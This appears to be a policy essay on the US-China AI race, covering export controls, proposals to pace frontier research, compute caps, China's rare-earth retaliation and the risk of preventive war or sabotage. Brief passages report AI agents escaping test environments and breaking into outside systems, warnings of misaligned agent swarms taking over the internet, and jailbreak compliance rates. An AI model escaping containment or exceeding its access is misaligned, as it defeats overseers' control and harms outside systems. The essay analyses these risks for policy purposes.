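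A country can gain such a lead by developing AI faster, which leaves less time to be careful, or by slowing its rival. Amodei favored export controls because they widen the gap without reducing that time, though he admitted that the plan "may be futile".

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that if the United States had a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028, China would not match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030, and democracies would have time to write rules for AI. In a close race, Anthropic expects companies to release models without proper testing and governments to avoid regulating them.

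Amodei gives the example of using a quarter of the lead. That would be three to six months of the lead Anthropic is aiming for, but only one to two months of the four-to-seven-month lead American models had in 2026. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the lead at six to nine months, a quarter of which is still at most a little over two months.

The lead may also come too late. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, labs will need the extra time for safety work by September 2027 at the latest, before the 12-to-24-month lead is supposed to exist.

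His proposed response was to pace the frontier. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

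- frontier companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have
- companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance

In November Amodei proposed writing much of this into American law, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He wanted the US government to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

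If the United States slowed down by a year or two, the delay would be longer than its lead in models, and China would overtake it unless something slowed China too. This is why Amodei's pacing proposals depend on export controls.

Safety work done during a slowdown also makes only the slower country's models safer. Anthropic notes that only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In US government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a way around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. If a Chinese lab builds an equally dangerous model seven months later without the safety work, the American effort has only postponed part of the danger. That effort would do more if Chinese labs adopted the results, and Amodei said in 2025 that he would be happy for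 DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

In a paper for Forethought, Parrack accepts that pacing is good for safety and asks whether it would set the United States back too much. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that labs use for it, while continuing to deploy AI. Parrack concludes that the United States can accept the slowdown because its important advantage is in compute, where it has years to spare, rather than in models.

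Part of the argument is that developing AI at full speed causes accidents that delay progress. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems, and the company later notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release set the company back by weeks to months. Losing two months in a year equals running at 83% of full speed all year, so a modest slowdown could prevent such accidents without slowing overall progress.

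A larger slowdown would have to rely on the chip advantage. At Parrack's 3.5-to-1 compute ratio between the leading labs, the American lab can match the Chinese one with 29% of the compute it now uses for research, if both have equally good models and put the same share of their compute into research. It could use the rest for safety, security and customers.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how regulators might cap the share of compute that companies use for research to make models more capable. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in such research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI) by about a year.

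Their 15% cap is close to the limit implied by Parrack's numbers. An American lab that starts at 64% could go down to 18% (64 divided by 3.5) and still match a Chinese lab that stays at 64%. At 15%, its research would be about nine-tenths as fast as the Chinese lab's under the square root rule, and the American lead would shrink by about a month a year at most. The 64% is an invented example, so the closeness of 15% to 18% means little. But the calculation suggests that, with a compute advantage of 3.5 to 1, an American lab could follow a strict cap and roughly keep its lead, with no margin.

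Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

Parrack considers three objections. China might pool its compute when the United States can't, export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. The room for slowing down shrinks quickly in the first two cases:

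| Situation | Compute advantage of a US lab | Research compute it needs to match China | Amount it can cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack's estimate | 3.5 to 1 | 29% | 71% |
| Chinese lab gets twice the compute because controls fail | 1.75 to 1 | 57% | 43% |
| China pools everything, US compute is split among five labs | 1.8 to 1 | 56% | 44% |
| As above, but the five US labs hold only half of US compute | 0.9 to 1 | 111% | Nothing |

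American labs could also work together, but Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination among companies are legally difficult and need government support. China would have practical trouble pooling its chips too, so the scenario in the last row is unlikely, but a paced American lab would have no protection against it.

A compute advantage lasts only as long as the United States limits what China can get. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI or give the United States more time, for reasons that include smuggling. The reply is that a pacing policy is easy to reverse if the controls fail, because a lab that has moved chips from research to customers can move them back.

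In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) quotes Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, a defense company that sells AI-driven weapons. Brose says that a lost lead in AI may be impossible to recover. In this argument, the leading country uses its AI to build better AI, so it keeps pulling away. Anduril would benefit from a faster race, but the argument still deserves an answer.

If an American lab returned to using all its compute and progressed 1.45 times as fast as its Chinese rival, the rate estimated earlier, it would need about seven months to close a three-month gap (3 / 0.45). This fails if the Chinese models are so much better at research that they make up for the chip shortage, as in the case Brose has in mind. It also depends on the US government noticing that American labs have fallen behind. CSIS's warning that the United States might learn of a major Chinese advance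 only one or two years later is therefore the most serious problem for pacing. The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan can report on American labs, but nobody does the same job in Chinese labs.

### If China copies or steals the models

Parrack argues that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can take over much of it overnight by distilling models, stealing their parameters or copying research secrets. Parrack also cites RAND's work to argue that frontier labs are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign state without help.

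Theft would erase the US lead in models but not in chips. The United States would still have about nine times as many AI workers as China running the same model, and its labs could start to pull ahead again. If their lead grew by 0.45 months per month, they would need about 16 months to rebuild a seven-month lead and more than two years to rebuild a 12-month lead. A successful theft every two years would therefore stop them from reaching Anthropic's target.

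Theft could also undo the safety work. A lab may spend six months training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the parameters can remove those safeguards, as people already do with open-weight models.

China's copying of American AI is a reason for pacing as well as a reason not to rely on the lead. Parrack wants labs to use the extra time to improve their security. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that American pacing would slow China down, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. The more of China's progress comes from copying, the less the United States loses by slowing down. If Chinese labs relied entirely on copying, they could never overtake the labs they copied from, however slowly those labs went. But Chinese labs also have strong researchers of their own, so American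 pacing would slow them less than that.

### Whether leaders have used their margin

American models have been ahead by about seven months on average since 2023, but there is little sign that the United States deliberately used much of that time for safety. OpenAI did cancel a release over safety concerns, but its pauses came after agents had escaped. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, though this is the company's own account.

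A lead over China doesn't give any single lab much freedom to slow down. Anthropic's closest competitors are OpenAI and Google, and if it waits six months, they will pass it. Amodei acknowledged this problem in 2025, pointing out that one law could bind all the American companies. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked for government help in an open letter that supported an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development.

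The US government has mostly treated the lead as something to protect. Hegseth's military AI strategy ranks the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect alignment. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the White House has also backed voluntary steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators.

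*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, criticizes this way of thinking. Abiri argues that countries drop safety rules for fear of falling behind one another and get only a brief advantage in return. As evidence, the essay notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Such percentages measure ability poorly, but Abiri's broader point holds because every estimate puts the current gap at less than a year. A commentary in Lawfare also rejects the assumption that the United States can't risk regulating AI because China won't.

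The safety argument can easily fail, because a leader who considers a narrow lead too small to give up and a wide one too valuable to risk will never slow down. Amodei's 2025 example avoids this problem by specifying both the size of the lead and how much of it to use for safety. But in 2026 he called for pacing with less than a third of that lead, which suggests that the danger he saw mattered more to him than the size of the lead.

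### Whether a lead makes China negotiate

Anthropic claims that the prospects for productive engagement with China on AI safety "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It also expects a commanding lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, trade and other disputes. The argument is that China has little reason to accept limits until it expects to lose the AI race.

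In a simple model, the winner of the race gets everything (a value of 1), the loser gets nothing, and racing has a probability *d* of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. A deal would avoid the catastrophe and split the value equally, giving each side 0.5. A country with probability *p* of winning if there is no catastrophe can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from racing, so it should prefer the deal when that is less than 0.5.

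| Leader's chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe that makes an equal deal better for the leader |
|---|---|
| 50% | Any risk at all |
| 60% | Above 17% |
| 90% | Above 44% |

The country that is behind prefers the deal in every row, so Anthropic is right that a bigger lead should make China more eager to negotiate. But a bigger lead also makes the United States less willing to accept equal terms.

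The leader could demand unequal terms instead. If it has a 90% chance of winning, both countries would do better under a deal that gives it 90% of the value than by racing, at any level of risk. Goldstein and Salib (*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, 2026) think China would refuse such terms because it won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want a mutual deal, and argue that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage one. They agree with Anthropic about using leverage but disagree about locking in a lead.

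China might also refuse because it doesn't trust the United States to keep its word. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back than race as long as it believes the other will hold back too. They argue that countries race because they believe superintelligence would bring decisive military power, and that this same belief makes the race dangerous for everyone, including the winner.

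A large lead makes this trust harder to build. If both countries agreed to slow down and the one with nine times the compute cheated, the other probably couldn't catch up. The weaker country would therefore need much better inspections than the leader would. It might also fear that the leader would use the pause to make its advantage permanent, and it might turn to sabotage instead of agreeing to slow down.

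Evidence of danger could help more than a lead. In the model, a higher *d* makes the deal more attractive to both countries, whoever is ahead. Amodei similarly doubted in 2025 that anything short of very convincing proof of a threat to everyone would persuade two superpowers to hold back. He guessed that treaties without such proof might make things 10% safer, and he thought that was still worth having.

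### What the two governments agreed in 2026

In early 2025, Amodei believed that American officials had tried to discuss AI safety with China and found little interest. There was more interest eighteen months later. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, 2026.

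Five days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported China's confirmation and said the next round would be in November. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026)).

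Bessent said on November 10 that the United States and China would alert each other directly to serious incidents and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They made no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if runaway American agents attacked Chinese computers and Beijing mistook the attack for a US government operation.

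Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi asked for coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Until both governments publish the same commitment, it is safer to treat this one as the American account of what was said.

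These contacts partly support Anthropic's claim, since China agreed to talk while it was behind. But the American lead in models was only months long, much smaller than the commanding advantage Anthropic describes. The year's accidents may explain the change at least as well, because they gave both governments a concrete reason to want a hotline.

The reluctance in Shenzhen also came mainly from the leading country, the United States. Xi urged safety coordination, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The simple model predicts this, but Trump also has other reasons to dislike such rules, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the leader down.

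Washington has not tried to trade its compute advantage for safety commitments. It kept export controls out of the September talks and tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Leverage produces concessions only if a government offers to give something up or threatens to take something away, and Amodei's policy of keeping export controls in place rules out offering to relax them. The one relaxation already available, on H200 chips, may not matter much to Beijing, since Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

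## How China can retaliate through trade and raw materials

China can answer American chip controls by withholding rare earths and other metals that factories in the United States and allied countries can't easily get elsewhere. When it did this in 2025, Washington gave up some of its newer controls but kept the ban on exporting its best AI chips to China. In November 2026 Washington tightened the controls again. China threatened countermeasures but does not appear to have taken any against the new rule by early December.

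### What China supplies

Rare earths are 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from each other. Separating them can take hundreds of chemical stages, as Sanderson explains in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (2026), a paper for the British defense institute RUSI. Most of their economic value comes from permanent magnets, which are used in electric car motors, robot motors and missile guidance systems. These magnets mainly use two light rare earths, neodymium and praseodymium. Small amounts of two heavy rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, keep the magnets from losing strength when hot. Yttrium is used as a coating that stops jet engine parts from melting.

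According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), China refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and made 94% of the world's sintered magnets, up from about half of them in 2005. Among rare earths, mining is most concentrated for the heavy ones. China and Myanmar together mine 83% of them, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths*. China also exports gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into semiconductors and weapons.

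Chips already running in a data center need no new supplies of these materials, so a cutoff would at first do little to reduce American computing power. It would hurt carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and arms makers, who would then press Washington to settle.

### How China's licenses work

A Chinese company exporting a controlled rare earth has to apply for a license and declare the end user before shipment. Officials decide case by case and can pressure a buyer without refusing a license. Sanderson found that delay was the biggest problem for British companies in 2025. The legal basis for the controls is that the materials are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The boundary between the two is vague, which gives officials a lot of discretion.

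The system also lets China treat countries differently. When it eased its restrictions in November 2025, magnet shipments to Europe were 60% higher than a year before, while American imports were 11% lower, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*.

China can do this without losing many sales. It exported 57,392 tons of rare earth magnets in 2025, only 1.3% less than in 2024, according to customs data that S&P Global cites. Sanderson argues that the system was meant to let China keep selling finished magnets to the world while retaining the power to decide who gets the materials for weapons.

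### The record since 2024

| Date | American step | Chinese measure | What Washington did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | Kept the controls |
| April 2025 | Tariffs and chip controls | Licenses for seven rare earths | Cut tariffs, later allowed H20 sales |
| October 2025 | Blacklist extended to subsidiaries | Licenses for foreign goods that contain Chinese rare earths | Suspended the extension for a year |
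| June 2026 | More firms on its list of Chinese military companies | Measures against 56 American firms | No known concession |
| August 2026 | Limits on Chinese telecoms, drones and robots | Drone export controls, six US entities blacklisted | No known concession |
| November 2026 | Rule on remote access to AI chips | A threat | Let the rule take effect |

**Gallium, germanium and antimony.** China's Ministry of Commerce issued Announcement 46 on December 3, 2024, one day after the US Commerce Department released its controls on memory and chipmaking tools. The first clause bans exports of all dual-use items to American military users or for military purposes. The second bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any American buyer "in principle" and requires stricter checks on graphite exports. This is the clearest case of retaliation against the compute strategy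 itself, but it didn't work, since the American controls are still in force.

China began requiring export licenses for seven medium and heavy rare earths, and for magnets containing them, on April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world. CSIS names both the tariffs and the chip controls as triggers. China also put 11 American entities on its "unreliable entity list" that day, which bars them from trade with China and new investment there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

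Within weeks, carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan were running short of magnets. Some cut production and a few temporarily closed factories. The shortage of yttrium was worse: China sent the United States 333 tons in the eight months before April 2025 and only 17 tons in the next eight. Aerospace manufacturers rationed what they had and warned that they might have to stop making some products.

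Washington quickly negotiated a 90-day truce, and both sides cut their tariffs. In July, the Trump administration made a concession on compute by lifting its April block on sales of Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip made for the Chinese market. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the deal on magnets.

In October 2025 China announced much broader controls on rare earths. Ten days earlier, at the end of September, the US Commerce Department had extended its Entity List to companies at least half-owned by firms already on it, which would have covered thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. Under China's new controls, foreign companies would need Chinese approval to sell products with even traces of Chinese rare earths. This copied the foreign direct product rule, which the United States uses to stop TSMC from supplying China. China also restricted the movement of skilled workers and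 technology to foreign rare earth projects, and extended its controls to some industrial diamonds and battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). For the first time the controls targeted chipmaking directly, because China would individually review applications to use rare earths for advanced chips.

These measures did little damage because China suspended them before most took effect. Trump and Xi Jinping reached an agreement in South Korea at the end of October. China paused the October controls for a year, and later in November it also paused the second clause of Announcement 46. Washington suspended its subsidiary rule, also for a year.

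Throughout the truce, China kept the two export controls that matter most to the American military: the April license requirements, as Mining Technology notes, and the ban on exports to American military users. Sanderson expects China to keep the license requirements whatever happens in the trade war.

China has also acted against American chip companies. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory. It opened an antitrust case against Nvidia in December 2024 and made a preliminary finding of a violation in September 2025. A month later it started investigating Qualcomm. The White House said China agreed to end such investigations as part of the November 2025 truce.

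Such measures are a poor way to reduce the US and allied lead in computing power. If China shut Nvidia out of its market, its own developers would have fewer chips, which is what supporters of the export controls want. The measures work only indirectly, by giving companies with influence in Washington a reason to lobby for looser controls.

### Smaller measures during the truce

The truce did not end retaliation. On June 22, 2026, China responded to the US list of companies linked to the Chinese military by putting 10 American entities on its export control list and barring government agencies from buying the products of 46 others, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop wrongdoings of adding Chinese firms* (2026).

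On August 5, China tightened export controls on drones and their components, blacklisted six American entities and began a security review of imported printers and copiers. The government said it was responding to American restrictions on products such as routers, drones and submarine cables, and called its measures "overall restrained" (China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026)). But every shipment of drones or key components to the United States now needs individual review, which could still hurt the Pentagon's effort to buy cheap drones in large numbers.

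China treated Japan much more harshly. In January 2026 it imposed dual-use controls on Japan, which CSIS describes as an attempt to deter Japanese support for Taiwan. Japan received no dysprosium or terbium products from China between January and June, according to trade data that Shine cites on the mining news site Skillings. Japanese manufacturers were getting only about two-thirds of the rare earths they needed. If China cut off the United States in the same way, the effect would probably be at least as painful, since the United States makes far fewer magnets than Japan does.

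### The response to the November 2026 rule

A day after the US Commerce Department released its rule on renting AI chips abroad, China's Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion". The rule still took effect on November 19, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen, and on November 23 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips.

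The next day, China extended a concession by announcing that the suspended part of Announcement 46 would stay suspended from November 28 until January 27, 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). American companies can therefore keep buying gallium, germanium and antimony for civilian use, but the ban on exports to US military users remains.

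A Chinese government researcher told Global Times, a state newspaper, that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". But it lasts only two months, while the 2025 suspension lasted a year. China also extended its suspension of the October 2025 rare earth controls by two months, until the trade truce ends on January 10. Both suspensions expire before February 17, the deadline for data centers that already rent large amounts of compute to Chinese firms to get an American license. China can therefore bring back its controls just before the license rule applies to existing rentals. The timing may be a coincidence, since China set the January 10 date before the rule came out.

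China has kept criticizing American policy since then. On December 1 the Commerce Ministry objected to a US advisory about the risks of doing business in China, according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026). But China doesn't seem to have carried out its threat over the chip rule. It might have delayed licenses without announcing it, which would show up in customs data only later.

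### Whether fear of retaliation limits American controls

CSIS argues that China's rare earth controls have "repeatedly restrained" the use of American tariffs, sanctions and export controls. Rhodium Group expects this to continue. It thinks US policy will most likely follow a "muddled" path between a deal with China and full enforcement, partly because officials worry about retaliation and partly because technology executives gain and lose influence in the White House.

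The sale of the H20 AI chip is the best evidence for this view, because a cabinet member openly linked it to the supply of magnets. The suspended subsidiary rule is nearly as strong, since Washington dropped it in the same agreement in which China dropped its October controls. The H200 is weaker evidence. Trump announced in December 2025, a month after the truce began, that he would allow its sale to China, but Nvidia had lobbied for this and the administration also gave commercial reasons.

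The November 2026 rule is evidence that fear of Chinese retaliation was not the main thing holding Washington back. If it had been, Washington had good reason to wait until after the summit, since China's hold on rare earths was as strong that month as in October and the truce was due to expire in January. Nvidia's position, however, had changed. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, dates the administration's effort to close loopholes to the resignation of Jensen Huang, the best-known opponent of the controls. This suggests that chip industry lobbying had delayed the rule at least as much as the threat of retaliation had. If so, the effort may not last, because Nvidia reinstated Huang on the day Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

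The summit gave neither side much. Trump wanted China to ease its curbs on rare earths, but the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned neither rare earths nor chip controls. Rare earth shipments to the United States were still far below their level before the trade war. A former Chinese diplomat told Reuters that China had learned to fulfill its promises "step by step", which leaves it something to withhold if Washington gets tougher.

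The record fits a narrower claim than CSIS's. China has won concessions on compute only with rare earths, and only on new controls or on chips well below the best. Washington has never traded away the core of the strategy, the ban on top AI chips and the tools to make them. Ending H20 and H200 sales would still have value. Rhodium Group's enforcement scenario, which ends H200 licenses, smuggling and unregulated rentals, would add seven to nine months to the lead at the growth rates used earlier. If fear of retaliation kept the US from taking any of these steps, Washington would forgo roughly that much lead.

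The chip controls make Chinese retaliation more likely, but abandoning the compute strategy would not remove the danger, because China would still have its leverage and other reasons to use it. Tariffs did more than chip controls to set off the April 2025 restrictions, and the 2026 measures responded to American moves against other Chinese industries. Sanderson writes that China already had the framework for its rare earth controls before the trade war gave it an opportunity to use them.

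### What retaliation costs China, and how far replacement has come

The usual reply is that China can't use export controls often, because each use drives customers to other suppliers. CSIS says the controls have "backfired" in this way. The Trump administration has committed over $7.3 billion to rare earth mines, refineries and magnet factories. It bought a $400 million stake in MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine in California, and guaranteed the company at least $110 per kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium for ten years.

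New suppliers need a guaranteed price because Chinese producers are cheaper. Those that depend on high prices can go bankrupt when China resumes exports and prices fall, which makes investors cautious. According to S&P Global, buyers outside China now pay a premium for secure supply, which helps new suppliers.

The United States has made real progress on light rare earths. It produced 8,900 tons of rare earth compounds and metals in 2025, the most in decades, and imported 18,100 tons, of which 71% came from China. China still supplied nearly half of American consumption (0.71 × 18,100 / 27,000 = 48%). This figure excludes the Chinese magnets inside cars and machines imported from US allies.

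The Australian company Lynas, the largest producer of separated rare earths outside China, made 3,407 tons of neodymium-praseodymium oxide in the first half of its 2026 fiscal year, according to Pitts. Magnets are about 30% rare earth by weight, so a full year's output at that rate would be enough to make roughly 20,000 tons of magnets, or a third of what China exported in 2025. Turning the oxide into magnets is harder than producing it. Sanderson notes that companies outside China have lost much of the expertise in making alloys, processing powders and sintering.

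Production of heavy rare earths is much further behind. Mountain Pass ore is mostly bastnaesite, and dysprosium averages about 300 parts per million of the rare earths in that mineral. At that rate, 8,900 tons of rare earths would contain less than three tons of dysprosium. In May 2025, Lynas became the first company to produce dysprosium oxide commercially outside China, at its plant in Malaysia.

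Japan's experience shows how slow this can be. It began investing in other suppliers after China restricted exports in 2010, and put $250 million into Lynas more than a decade before Washington took a serious interest. Fifteen years later it was still short of a third of what it needed. Shine reports that the new projects Japan supports need another one to two years to produce meaningful amounts.

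From January 1, 2027, US defense manufacturers may not use rare earth materials or magnets from China, and CSIS doubted that they could comply without a lot more capacity. They also have to replace munitions used in Iran. A lead in compute may produce better software for missiles and drones, but manufacturers would still need magnets to build them.

China has a weakness too, because it imports much of its heavy rare earth ore from Myanmar. Its magnet makers are trying to use less dysprosium and terbium, though Sanderson warns that this will take time and may not be possible for some applications. A disruption in Myanmar would hurt Chinese factories as well as their foreign customers and probably lead China to keep more of its supply at home.

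A research director at the consultancy Project Blue told S&P Global in early 2026 that he expected disruptions to last through 2027, especially for heavy rare earths. Anthropic hopes the United States will have a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI models by 2028. For most of the time the United States would spend trying to build that lead, China will still be able to stop some American and allied factories within weeks.

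## Whether a growing lead could provoke sabotage or war

China might go much further than trade restrictions if its leaders expected AI to leave their country permanently weaker than the United States. They could sabotage American AI projects, or go to war while they still had a reasonable chance of winning. Neither looks likely while American models are only months ahead. Supporters of the strategy hope the lead will begin to grow very quickly, but that is when the risk would be highest.

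Part of the problem is the security dilemma. When one country arms to protect itself, others can't be sure of its intentions, so they arm too and everyone ends up less safe. American officials describe the compute lead as protection against authoritarian AI, but Chinese officials could reasonably see it as preparation for blackmail.

### Why a weakening state might attack first

In his 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon described a harsher problem, which arises even when two states understand each other's intentions perfectly. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is always some deal that both would prefer. But a state that is about to become much stronger can't credibly promise to keep to such a deal, because nobody could stop it from demanding better terms later. Its rival may attack even without expecting an invasion, because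 it fears, in Fearon's words, "the peace it will have to accept" once the other state is stronger.

In Fearon's model, state A is getting stronger and state B is falling behind. Each year A demands a share of whatever they are disputing, and B either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. B attacks in the first year if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where:

- *p*₁ is A's chance of winning a war this year
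- *p*₂ is A's chance of winning from next year on
- *c* is what a war would cost B, in years' worth of everything in dispute
- δ is the value B puts on something next year, compared with having it now

Suppose A's chance of winning is about to rise from 50% to 80%, δ is 0.9, and B would lose the equivalent of one year's worth of everything in dispute by going to war. The left side is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 and the right side is 0.1² = 0.01, so B attacks.

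At this discount rate, if owning everything for one year is worth 1, owning it forever is worth 10 today. War gives B half of that, minus a loss of 1 from fighting, so it can expect 4. If B waits, A can give it at most everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year A will demand 90%, because B would give up a little extra to avoid the losses from fighting. B's remaining 10% is worth 0.9 today, so waiting is worth at most 1.9, less than B can expect from war.

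The speed of the change matters as much as its size. A rise in A's chance of winning from 50% to 55% would not lead to war even if fighting did neither side any harm, because 0.9 × 0.55 is less than 0.5. If A's chance rose from 50% by three points a year, it would still reach 80% after ten years, but A could concede enough each year to make waiting worthwhile for B.

B also won't attack if it expects large enough losses from a war. In the 50%-to-80% example, those losses would have to exceed four years' worth of everything in dispute. (With losses that large, A can demand everything from next year on, so this threshold comes from comparing the payoffs directly, not from the formula.) The losses from a nuclear war would surely exceed it.

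Fearon also argues that the rising state could avoid such a conflict by handing over or limiting some of the sources of its new strength. Selling H200 chips to China does this to a small extent, although the Trump administration defended the sales on other grounds. Pacing American AI research would also do this, but only if China believed the limits would last. Because pacing is easy to reverse, it is safer for the United States but less reassuring to China.

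### What Beijing would have to believe

This model describes China's position only if Chinese leaders expect AI to change the military balance greatly within a few years, and think they could prevent this by attacking and could bear the consequences.

Fearon himself doubts that AI will change the balance of power that much. In one of the five papers collected in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nuclear weapons will still protect the country that is behind in AI. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Even a very capable AI couldn't test a disarming strike in advance. A country that faced near-perfect missile defenses could smuggle nuclear devices into its enemy's cities instead. Fearon concludes that being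 first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most tasks) would not give a military advantage large enough to justify a preemptive attack.

However, Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders might not share this view, and that they act on what they believe. A Chinese government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have the same reason to attack as one that was right.

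In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects very capable AI to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give either country complete dominance. Others expect AI to leap ahead within months once it does all of its own research. The speedup METR estimated at Anthropic is large, but so far it fits the gradual view better.

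To eliminate the American lead in compute by attacking data centers, China would have to destroy 86% of the American stock if the ratio is 7.2 to 1, or 89% if it is 9 to 1. Colossus 2, the largest data center, has computing power equal to only about 9% of the American stock at the end of 2025. At the growth rates used earlier for the national lead, the United States would replace that much in four to six weeks. Sabotaging one lab at a critical moment could still matter even if it destroyed only a small share of the stock, because only a few labs build frontier models.

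### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known prediction that a lead in AI would provoke attacks comes from "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of Scale AI. They argue that any major power would act to stop a rival from using AI to gain overwhelming power. It would start with covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers as a last resort. Since every country could expect this, they argue, none would dare to try for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

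To make this situation more stable, the authors also want governments to tell each other what would provoke sabotage, agree on ways to inspect AI projects, and put data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Critics think the comparison with nuclear weapons fails in important ways. The table summarizes several differences that Wildeford and Delaney describe in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

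| What deterrence needs | Nuclear attack | Bid for AI dominance |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line | A missile launch | No obvious level of progress |
| Visibility | Countries can see missiles coming | Labs can hide their methods and possibly their sites |
| Attribution | The attacker is known | AI could disguise who ordered a cyberattack |
| A reliable response | Retaliation would almost certainly succeed | Sabotage may only cause a delay |

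Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this criticism judges MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, while sabotage would stop a dangerous project before it finished. A country that expects to lose its project has a reason to hold back even if it never learns who was responsible. This answers the objection about attribution, but a saboteur still has to know when to act and be able to do enough damage.

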